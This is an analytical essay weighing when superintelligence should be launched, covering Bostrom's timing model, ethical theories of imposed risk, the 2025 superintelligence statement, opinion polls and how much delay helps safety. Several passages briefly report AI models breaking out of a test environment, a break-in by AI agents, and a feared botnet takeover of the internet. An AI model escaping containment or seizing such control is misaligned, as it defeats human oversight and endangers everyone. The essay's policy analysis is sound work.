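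His simplest calculation allows only two choices, launching now or never. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which works out at roughly 1,400 years of life. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years if they launch and 40 if they don't. Launching gives them more years as long as

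*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The threshold depends mostly on the 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a superintelligence that adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing turns out to be harder to cure, in which case the threshold drops to 33 per cent. It rises to 67 per cent if each year after the launch is also twice as good as a year now.

The calculation also depends on everyone receiving the longer life. A reader commenting on the online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only billionaires received the treatment. If one person in a hundred receives it and the others keep their 40 years, the average is 53.6 years and the threshold is about 25 per cent. Even that average is misleading, because 99 people in every hundred would be risking their lives for someone else's treatment.

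Even on Bostrom's assumptions, a developer that can wait should not launch at a 97 per cent risk of catastrophe, because launching later would be better than launching now or never launching.

### When waiting is possible

Waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's timing model balances the two. The following simplified case is an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. Let *p* be the probability that a launch kills everyone, and let it fall at a rate *r* a year. Let *m* be the yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes and *L* the number of years people can expect after a successful launch. Someone alive today who waits *t* years for the launch can expect

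E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*mt*))/*m* + e^(−*mt*) · (1 − *p*) · *L*

years of life. The first part is the time she lives before the launch. The rest is her chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the years she then gains. Differentiating shows that a longer wait pays as long as

*r* · *p* > *m*(1 − *p*) − 1/*L*.

The left side is the yearly improvement in the chance of a successful launch. On the right, *m*(1 − *p*) is the chance that she dies this year and misses a launch that would have worked. The 1/*L* term is a small credit for the year of ordinary life she has while waiting.

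Suppose that *p* starts at 20 per cent, *r* is 10 per cent, *L* is 1,400 years and mortality, *m*, is 1 per cent a year. Waiting initially improves the odds of avoiding catastrophe at a rate of 2 percentage points a year, against a loss equivalent to about 0.7 points. The gain shrinks in later years because there is less risk left to remove. It equals the loss when the risk has fallen to *p*\* = (*m* − 1/*L*)/(*m* + *r*).

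| Yearly mortality | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.6 years | 8.4% |
| 2.5% | 0.3 years | 19.4% |

Bostrom uses 2.5 per cent (1/40). He gets a wait of 8.1 months (about 0.7 years) for this case instead of 0.3 years, because he lets the risk fall by a full 10 per cent each year, which is a continuous rate of about 10.5 per cent.

Bostrom's assumption of a constant 2.5 per cent annual death rate is questionable. It gives people 40 more years on average, but real people's risk of dying is low for decades and then climbs. Only the death rate during the wait matters for the rule above. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of roughly 8 billion people. That rate would rise as the people now alive aged, so 1 per cent is a reasonable round figure for the next ten years. At 1 per cent, the best wait in this example is closer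 to nine years than to eight months, even for someone who cares only about people now alive.

The risk remaining at the best time to launch depends on the rate of safety progress, not on how dangerous the technology was at the start. If *p* began at 50 per cent, people would wait longer, but at a mortality of 2.5 per cent they would still launch with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the risk halved every year instead, the best time to launch would be when it had fallen to about 3 per cent. With no progress, the formula gives 97 per cent, because waiting then achieves nothing.

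Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon lowers the risk enough and slow progress means that waiting lowers it very little. The longest delays are worthwhile at rates in between, so the answer depends heavily on the rate of progress, *r*, which nobody knows how to measure well.

The same reasoning works on the impersonal view with two changes. Because later people can benefit in place of those who die before the launch, *m* becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. *L* becomes the length of humanity's future after a successful launch, which could be so long that 1/*L* is practically zero. Bostrom credits a model of this kind to Binder (2021). If *m* is 0.1 per cent, while *p* still starts at 20 per cent and *r* is still 10 per cent, the best wait is about 30 years, by which time the risk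 from launching is about 1 per cent. If *m* is 0.01 per cent, the best wait is about 53 years. So even someone who counts every future life might wait for decades rather than millions of years, because hardly any risk is left to remove after that.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds several complications to his timing model. The table shows his results if safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Each row includes the complications from the rows above it.

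| Assumptions | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra years worth less to those who have many | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

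Discounting makes people wait longer because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future, while the risk of dying at the launch is immediate. But if life after the launch is much better, a higher discount rate can bring the launch forward, because impatient people want to reach that better life sooner.

The prospect of a much better life after AI is launched favours launching earlier, but only up to a point, because it also gives people more reason to make sure they reach that life. With a 3 per cent discount rate and 10 per cent safety progress, launching immediately is never best if the risk of catastrophe is above about 34 per cent, even if life afterwards would be ten thousand times better.

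The last row allows for caution. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He therefore lets the value of *x* years rise as *x* to the power 0.74, a figure based on studies in health economics. Doubling a person's remaining years then multiplies their value by 1.67, so the person would refuse the coin toss but would still accept up to a 40 per cent chance of immediate death for the same reward. Many people would surely refuse that too, so Bostrom's allowance for caution may be too small for gambles this large.

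### Fast to the capability, then a pause

So far, safety research has progressed at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once developers had the finished system, because they could test its actual behaviour and use its abilities in their research. He splits the time before launch into a period before superintelligence is possible and a deliberate pause after that.

In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is five years away and safety work removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year until then. Once developers have the system, the yearly rate rises to 70 per cent for 0.3 years, drops to 25 per cent for the following year, and then falls to 5 per cent and later 2 per cent. At these rates, the first five years remove 23 per cent of the initial risk, and the next 0.3 years remove about 30 per cent of what remains.

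If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and developers cannot shorten the five years needed to build the system, the best pause is 9.4 months. They would then launch after 5.8 years, at a risk of about 9.4 per cent. If they could have the system immediately, the best plan would be to take it and pause for 1.3 years. They would launch 4.5 years earlier, at a risk of about 10.5 per cent, which is only about one percentage point higher. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to the capability and then being ready to pause before full deployment.

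The advice depends on a burst of safety progress that Bostrom assumes in his model. He also assumes the burst is the same whether or not researchers have done the five years of earlier work. In practice, that work might produce the tests and monitoring tools that make the pause useful, and a team that skipped it could spend the first months of the pause building them.

The finished system also has to be safe enough to study. If it can break out during testing, as OpenAI's models did in July, much of the danger begins as soon as the system is capable, and Bostrom would often hurry to reach that point.

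He also models developers who don't know how dangerous their system is and who, during the pause, test it each time their work has removed another 20 per cent of the risk. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone still passes four times out of five. Even such crude tests are useful, because developers can launch early after repeated passes and hold back after repeated failures. In this model, the best plan is a rule for responding to the test results rather than a fixed launch date.

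The best length for a pause also depends on how likely people are to die while waiting. If systems close to superintelligence made wars or engineered diseases more likely, waiting would become more dangerous and the best pause would be shorter. Better medicine would make it longer. If people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years with about the same risk of dying as they now face in under ten years.

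Some readers thought Bostrom should have estimated how likely such medical progress is without superintelligence, instead of treating it as a side case. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said it has been slow so far. The disagreement matters because the surgery comparison is most persuasive if there is no other treatment.

### The old, the sick and the poor

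An average also hides differences in the dates people would choose. In the simplified case above, with a 20 per cent risk falling by 10 per cent a year, someone with a one in ten chance of dying this year should want an immediate launch. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low mortality that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so she has no reason to hurry until she gets older.

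Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favors launching AI earlier. People who are old or seriously ill may not live to see a safer launch, and those who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. He also finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though they are younger, because their life expectancy is lower.

One could argue that the young should count for more than people of 80, who have already had a full life. That would make the optimal delay much longer. Bostrom rejects this argument because people's reluctance to live very long may come from the illness and loneliness of old age today, which he assumes superintelligence could cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

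The study supports his claim that old people value their lives, but it could also support delay, because people who won't trade more than a month of life for excellent health may not want to risk everything on a launch either. Giving priority to the sick could equally be a reason to spend more on medicine now, which would help them without endangering anybody else.

### What the calculation leaves out

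One reader compared the 97 per cent threshold to killing 97 per cent of humanity to extend the lives of the other 3 per cent to 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find this monstrous, but in the simple model it is worth exactly as much as a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, because each person has the same chance of living and the same expected years in both cases. The launch may even be worse, since the killing would leave survivors who could have children.

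Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and he does not claim that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He added that killing people might be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that the killing would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others. These are good reasons to reject the offer, but the model does not include them, so anyone who gives them accepts that expected years of life alone cannot settle the question.

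In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people now alive, and mostly their well-being, although many of them also care what happens after they die. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 20 per cent or even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. And he accuses Bostrom of encouraging haste while leaving himself room to say, if anyone objects, that he was only exploring one moral view.

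Bostrom calls the person-affecting view one part of a larger analysis and writes that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. He points out that nobody controls the timing, and that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful developers or last much longer than intended. In the online discussion of the paper, he said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered, though he thinks it may deserve some weight. When the researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

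Häggström is right that the presentation invites this. Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if later generations do not count. A failed operation kills only the patient, while an AI catastrophe could also prevent later generations from existing.

Kulveit also pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom argues that the effects of caring about children roughly cancel out, because a grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may prefer an earlier one for hers. This seems right for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, which Bostrom left for separate work on existential risk.

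People disagree about how strong that wish is. One of Bostrom's defenders noted that people spend little on the distant future and are having fewer children. The defender also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when simply asked, did not find extinction uniquely bad. A critic replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Both may be right, since people can care about humanity's future but care more about their own families.

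The short waits in Bostrom's basic model depend on people caring almost nothing about anyone born later. Another reader reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and 10 per cent safety progress, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. If people gave up half of their life expectancy, every case in Bostrom's basic table would mean waiting at least 28 years.

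### Wealth, longer lives and irreversible harm

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about growth. A planner can run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and must choose when to switch it off. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to do so depends strongly on how quickly the benefit of extra money declines as people get richer. The planner would also accept a much higher total risk if the AI made people live longer.

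A single gamble illustrates both effects, though it is much simpler than Jones's model. Suppose a year of life is now worth six times what a person spends in a year. Let the benefit of spending *c* be a constant plus *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or plus the logarithm of *c* when γ is 1. A higher γ means extra money loses its value faster. The table shows the highest risk of immediate death worth taking for each prize.

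| γ | 10 times richer | 100 times richer | 100 times richer, living twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 43% | 72% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% | 57% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% | 54% |

When γ is 2, no amount of money justifies a risk above about 14 per cent, because someone who is already rich gains almost nothing from more. Doubling the length of life raises the limit above 50 per cent in every row. The case for accepting a high risk in Bostrom's paper therefore rests mainly on the centuries of extra life, and it would be far weaker if superintelligence made people rich without making them live much longer.

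Growth can also affect how careful people are. Bostrom notes that in earlier work Jones argued that safety is partly a luxury, so richer societies can reasonably give up some growth to protect lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) used the same idea to argue for faster growth. He suggested that humanity may now be rich enough to build dangerous technologies but too poor to spend heavily on protection, in which case growing faster would get it through the dangerous period sooner. This argument works only if people spend the new wealth on safety before the new technology harms them.

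The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue that society should adopt a powerful technology slowly when its harm might be irreversible and people can learn about the danger as they go. Suppose a technology has an 80 per cent chance of being harmless. If it is harmless, it brings a benefit of 100, spread evenly over ten years. If it is harmful, it causes a permanent loss of 200. Using it everywhere at once is worth 80 − 40 = 40 on average. Now suppose one industry in ten tries it for a year, which is long enough to reveal whether it is harmful, and the others adopt it only if it is harmless. The benefit is then 91 if the technology is harmless, and the loss is a tenth as large, or 20, if it is harmful, so the slow plan is worth about 69 on average.

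The trial's advantage comes almost entirely from the loss being permanent. If people could limit the full loss to 20 by stopping after a year, and the trial's loss to 2, immediate adoption would be worth 76 and the trial about 72. This is why it makes sense to release a phone assistant that sometimes pays a bill twice and correct it later, but not a system that could permanently take control away from people.

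A trial also has to limit how much harm a failure can do. A bank that tests software in one of its ten branches might lose a tenth as much money, but a single copy of a superintelligent system might be as dangerous as a thousand copies. Slow adoption protects people from that kind of harm only if developers can learn about the danger before they run the full system.

### Deaths during a delay

Slowing AI causes deaths, as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claims, if AI would have saved people who die during the delay. But a delay can also save lives by making a catastrophe less likely. The timing model lets us compare these two effects.

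The case most favourable to Andreessen is one in which a successful launch ends nearly all deaths at once. The expected number of lives lost to a year's delay is then about 62 million multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded. If safety work during that year removes 10 per cent of the risk of catastrophe, *p*, the delay also saves an average of 0.1 × *p* × 8 billion lives.

| Risk of killing everyone | Expected lives lost to a year's delay | Expected lives saved by it |
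|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61 million | 8 million |
| 5% | 59 million | 40 million |
| 10% | 56 million | 80 million |
| 20% | 50 million | 160 million |

Launching early and waiting lead to the same number of deaths when the risk of catastrophe is about 7 per cent. Below that, Andreessen is right on these assumptions, and delay causes a terrible loss of life. Above it, launching early leads to more deaths than waiting, even without counting future generations. The rate of safety progress matters just as much. At a risk of 20 per cent, a delay saves lives overall only if safety work removes more than about 3 per cent of the risk each year.

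Most delays under discussion would also lead to far fewer deaths than this. About 7 million people die in any six weeks, the minimum length of Anthropic's current training delay. The delay would lead to that many deaths only if it postponed by six weeks the day when AI could prevent nearly every death. A model that helped chemists find a few drugs somewhat faster would save far fewer people, and Amodei expects to recover some of the lost time.

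## May developers impose the risk, or the delay, on people who have not agreed?

Adding up lives and years leaves out who chose the danger. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, professional risk analysts often use "risk" to mean the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by how bad it would be. By that measure, a climber who accepts a 1 per cent chance of death runs the same risk as a villager who faces that chance because her neighbour stores explosives beside her house. But most people would say that only the neighbour has wronged anyone.

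If a company builds an AI system capable of killing everyone, most of the people it endangers have never agreed to the risk, but people who die of an illness while the company waits have not agreed to the delay either.

### When one person may endanger another

Nobody could live by a rule that required consent for every risk. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of driving. Most people think it is wrong to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is 1 in 1 billion, because otherwise nobody could drive. Philosophers have tried to explain which risks are acceptable and why.

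Robert Nozick began *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by claiming that individuals have rights that limit what any person or group may do to them (*Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He thought people could sometimes impose risks on others without their consent, provided they compensated anyone they harmed. A driver with insurance can meet that condition. So could an AI company whose phone assistant pays a bill twice, and perhaps one whose model causes a power cut. A company whose model caused human extinction could not, because nobody would be left to receive the money.

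Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity may owe compensation to the person they stop. A community that bars a man with epilepsy from driving should compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by helping with his taxi fares, but it owes nothing to someone it stops from playing Russian roulette on strangers. A developer forbidden to train a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone looks much more like the roulette player. Patients whom the system might have cured are a harder case, because nobody has forbidden them to do anything and so Nozick's principle doesn't cover them. But the principle rests on the idea that people who make themselves safer by disadvantaging someone else should compensate him, and that would be a reason to spend more on medical research during a delay.

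Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk unless something outweighs it. Social life would be impossible without exceptions, so he allows people to expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another slightly, and in return they can all travel. A pedestrian who never drives benefits too, because lorries deliver her food.

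Launching superintelligence might be a fair exchange, since everyone is mortal and almost everyone could gain from better medicine. But the people exposed to the risk would need to receive the benefit. A farmer in a country with no AI companies would bear the full risk of extinction, and he would have no claim to the benefits even if the developer's mission was to benefit everyone. The exchange is also one-sided, because the farmer has no comparable way to endanger the developer for his own profit.

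In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) recommends identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. Here is a rough version of that analysis for the choice between launching and waiting.

| Person | Could lose from a launch | Could lose from a delay | Has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chief executive | Her life | Profit and better medicine | Yes |
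| Healthy 20-year-old in the developer's country | Her life | Little, at first | As a voter |
| Patient with a year to live | Her last year | A possible cure | As a voter |
| Farmer in a country without AI companies | His life | Better medicine, if it reaches him | No |

It is troubling that the chief executive decides for everyone else while she has a large personal stake in going ahead, and that the farmer could lose everything but has no influence on either decision.

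### Objections taken one at a time

Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is permissible only if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. Contractualists compare objections one person at a time, so a million people's headaches cannot together outweigh one person's death. This approach seems to suit people who dislike Bostrom's averages, but contractualists disagree about what counts as an objection when nobody yet knows who will be harmed. *Ex ante* contractualists consider each person's prospects beforehand, while *ex post* contractualists consider the harms that people eventually suffer.

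The ex ante test can favour an early launch even more than adding up everyone's gains and losses does, if it compares people's objections one at a time. Suppose a launch today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and a launch in ten years would have an 8 per cent chance. A patient who will die within a year has an 80 per cent chance of surviving if the launch happens today and brings a cure, and no chance if developers wait. A healthy 20-year-old has an 80 per cent chance of surviving a launch today and about a 91 per cent chance of living through the wait and the later launch. Waiting lowers the patient's chance of survival by 80 percentage points, while launching today lowers the 20-year-old's by only 11. The patient therefore has the stronger objection, even if there are a million 20-year-olds for every patient like her.

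The ex post test is more favorable to the 20-year-old because it counts her loss in a catastrophe as her whole life rather than 11 percentage points. But the patient also loses her life if developers wait, and anyone applying the test still has to decide how much weight to give a death that probably won't happen.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism also cannot explain why people harmed by useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. On that view, if a practice improved everyone's prospects beforehand, nobody had an objection to it, including the people it later hurt. The paper is about routine risks, for which society can at least set up a compensation fund, whereas launching superintelligence would be a single gamble that nearly everyone would win or lose together.

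It also seems odd to let the patient's claim prevail simply because she has the most to lose. If a hospital could save her only by releasing a virus with an 11 per cent chance of killing each person in town, she couldn't demand that. Each neighbour would stand to lose less than she would gain, but the hospital would be attacking them, whereas it has done nothing to her.

### The patient who did not agree to wait

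Suppose a 45-year-old woman with motor neurone disease has perhaps two years to live. She might gladly consent to a dangerous experimental drug, but developers postpone a system that might have led to a treatment, without asking her. If the treatment would have arrived in time, the delay is as final for her as any catastrophe, and it doesn't help her that humanity can reconsider in five years.

A patient's consent is enough for a drug that only she takes, but not for an AI launch that also endangers her neighbours. If the neighbours' refusal blocks the launch, though, they impose the delay on her without her consent. When people disagree, a rule requiring everyone's consent would forbid both launching and waiting, and developers have to do one or the other. Lack of consent alone therefore can't settle which they should do.

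Many people would add that killing someone is worse than failing to save her. A developer whose system kills people has harmed them, while one who waits has let a disease take its course. This fits Nozick's view that rights forbid others to harm a patient but don't oblige anyone to invent a cure for her. A chemist who retires early doesn't violate future patients' rights, even if he would have discovered a cure for them.

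This argument is a good defence of a company that chooses to wait, but a weaker one of a government that makes it wait. Someone who stays on the beach while a swimmer drowns allows her to die, but someone who holds back the lifeguard also prevents her rescue. The Sanders and Casar bill would hold back companies that want to go ahead. The police may still stop a lifeguard who is about to drive through a crowd to reach the water, but they need good reason to think the crowd is in danger. A government therefore needs better evidence of danger to impose a delay than a company needs to choose one.

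The distinction between doing and allowing also has limits. Ambulance drivers put pedestrians at slightly greater risk to save patients, and few people object. So causing a death may be worse than allowing one, but not infinitely worse. If a death that a developer causes counts ten times as much as one it allows, the break-even risk for a year's delay in the earlier comparison falls from about 7 per cent to just under 1 per cent. The patient's argument fails at a 20 per cent risk but would be very strong at one in a billion.

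### The precautionary principle

People who favour delay often appeal to the precautionary principle. A usable version would say that if there is credible evidence an action could cause an irreversible catastrophe, whoever wants to take it must first show that the risk is acceptably low, even if scientists haven't settled how likely the catastrophe is. In AI, that burden of proof would fall on the developer. The principle could apply to the frontier model behind an assistant that books appointments, though not to the assistant itself.

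The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything. If any serious possible harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both launching AI, because it might kill people, and delaying it, because patients might die in the meantime. He argues that people think the principle gives an answer only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

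The version above mostly avoids this problem because it covers only irreversible catastrophes. Even tens of millions of deaths a year would leave survivors who can change course, whereas extinction would not. Sunstein himself has defended special precautions against harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible.

But delay might also lead to such a catastrophe. A more advanced AI might have helped to stop an engineered pandemic, or a careful developer's pause might let a reckless one build that AI first. The principle then applies to both choices, and people have to compare the evidence for each risk. OpenAI's models have broken out of a test environment, and pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, though neither has come close to ending humanity.

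Whether a loss is irreversible also depends on whose perspective one takes. The patient's death is irreversible for her. Anyone who treats extinction as a special case must think that humanity's survival matters beyond the lives of the people now alive, which the person-affecting view denies. The restricted principle won't persuade someone who holds that view, though the risk to their own life might.

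### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The institute complains that companies are pursuing the technology without broad public consent.

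The signatories come from unusually different backgrounds. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* counted more than 1,000 experts and public figures, including Bengio. By that evening the Future of Life Institute (2025) claimed over 15,000 signatures. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that they were asking for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

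The conditions for lifting the ban may never be met. The statement doesn't define a broad consensus, and some researchers, like Yampolskiy, think full control is impossible. If scientists have to develop superintelligence to learn whether it is safe, the ban would also prevent them from reaching the consensus that could end it. The statement also doesn't specify how much public support is enough, or in which countries. In a 2025 survey for the institute, 30 per cent of American adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Unless some of them change their minds, support in the United States can't rise above 70 per cent.

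Signatories can reply that if scientists never agree the technology is safe, nobody should build it. That is consistent, but it means asking the patient to accept a ban that might be permanent. The conditions also favour the ban, because the statement requires strong public support to lift it but not to impose it. The institute has tried to show that the public does support imposing it.

### What Americans tell pollsters

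That survey had 2,000 respondents. Its results appear in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), and the pollster Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives more detail. Other surveys covered the pace of AI, including those reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) report polls in which people had to choose between two approaches.

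| Source | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Daily Beast | US public, 2025 | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance rapidly despite possible errors? | 77% get it right, 23% advance rapidly |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, Sept–Oct 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never, or not until proven safe and controllable; 5% as quickly as possible |
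| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, Dec 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, Feb 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
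| AI Policy Institute | Same | Temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Los Angeles Times | US adults, Oct 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Few Americans in any of these polls want AI to go faster, but how much they want to slow it depends heavily on the question. The AI Policy Institute offered the same voters almost the same ban twice, and support for it fell from 63 to 21 per cent when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. The wording, in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), helps to explain the drop, because the standards it described would make companies build in guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control. Anyone who believed that such guardrails would work had little reason to choose a ban, but whether they can work is itself in dispute.

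Other poll questions mentioned little or no downside to delay. In the poll that The Daily Beast reported, the only downside was slower progress, and 77 per cent were willing to accept it to get AI right. The AI Policy Institute also found that 82 per cent of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, with 8 per cent against. That is close to the rule in dispute, but the question included no opposing argument. When the institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards and mentioned that China might carry on without restrictions, support was 55 per cent.

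When people rate policies one by one, they also give answers that seem to conflict. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause, so at least 37 per cent must have supported both. 58 per cent called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI, so at least 22 per cent gave that answer but also wanted to wait or never build it. These people may simply think that safety comes first. None of the questions in the table was about how many years people would wait for a cure.

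Support for stopping AI depends on what people imagine stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in September, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. In the same month, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for the Sanders and Casar ban on superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) also reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. These results are compatible, since a person can want to keep her phone assistant and still oppose a machine that could overpower humanity.

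The polls are good evidence that the public has not agreed to a race to superintelligence, but they don't show that it has consented to a delay. A person consents for herself, knowing roughly what she is agreeing to, so a majority can't consent for the woman with motor neurone disease. A majority can authorise a law that binds her, through elections and a legislature that has to hear her side. But a poll gives no one that authority, and Americans disagree about who should oversee AI. Fox News found that 28 per cent of voters wanted the technology industry to do it, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. All of these polls questioned only Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the people a catastrophe or a delay would affect.

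## Does waiting make AI safer?

Delaying AI could delay treatments for dying patients, so people who favour delay should have good reason to think it will achieve something. Delay lowers the risk only if developers use the time to learn or build something that would otherwise have come too late. How long that takes depends on what kind of work is still missing, and people who favour slowing down disagree widely about this.

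### One or two years, or many

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Second, after the Hugging Face break-in, he feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

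He also thinks current models give safety researchers "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes right and wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gained them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), more testing, and "operational excellence".

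Operational excellence is the easiest part of this to accept. It should take only weeks or months to arrange for existing monitors to run on every test, which OpenAI had failed to do before the break-in. It is much less clear whether a year or two is enough for the rest.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work.

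Part of this disagreement is about standards. A fall in risk from 40 per cent to 10 per cent would be a great reduction, but 10 per cent would still not be very small. Amodei also thinks developers can make the risks very small, so the two men seem to disagree about how hard the problem is as well, though neither bases his estimate on a measurement.

They also need to know how much time a given measure would really gain. Lifland's group has modelled the waiting periods that Amodei proposes, during which a developer would not be allowed to use a new frontier model to improve later ones.

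| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide distributions. The second row is based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even then, the rule gains less than half of the year Amodei hopes for, although he would let a regulator lengthen the wait substantially.

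Anthropic's postponement of pretraining gains far less. According to Lifland, a six-week delay in the model postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the real effect is slightly larger. Still, a six-week delay can achieve very little if a company spends it preparing a better training run.

### Work that needs time to think

Some theorists doubt that a lack of new models is holding alignment research back. The mathematical guarantees that Dalrymple and others hope for depend on ideas nobody has had yet, and one such idea often has to be worked out before the next. A mathematician who needs one theorem to prove another can't save time by hiring a colleague to prove both at once.

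Suppose the remaining safety work consists of 600 researcher-years that any number of people can share, plus a chain of ideas that takes ten years however many people work on it. Increasing the number of researchers from 100 to 1,000 would cut the shared work from six years to about seven months, but the whole job would still take ten years. If dangerous AI is eight years away, hiring more researchers won't get the work done in time, but delaying the AI by two years will.

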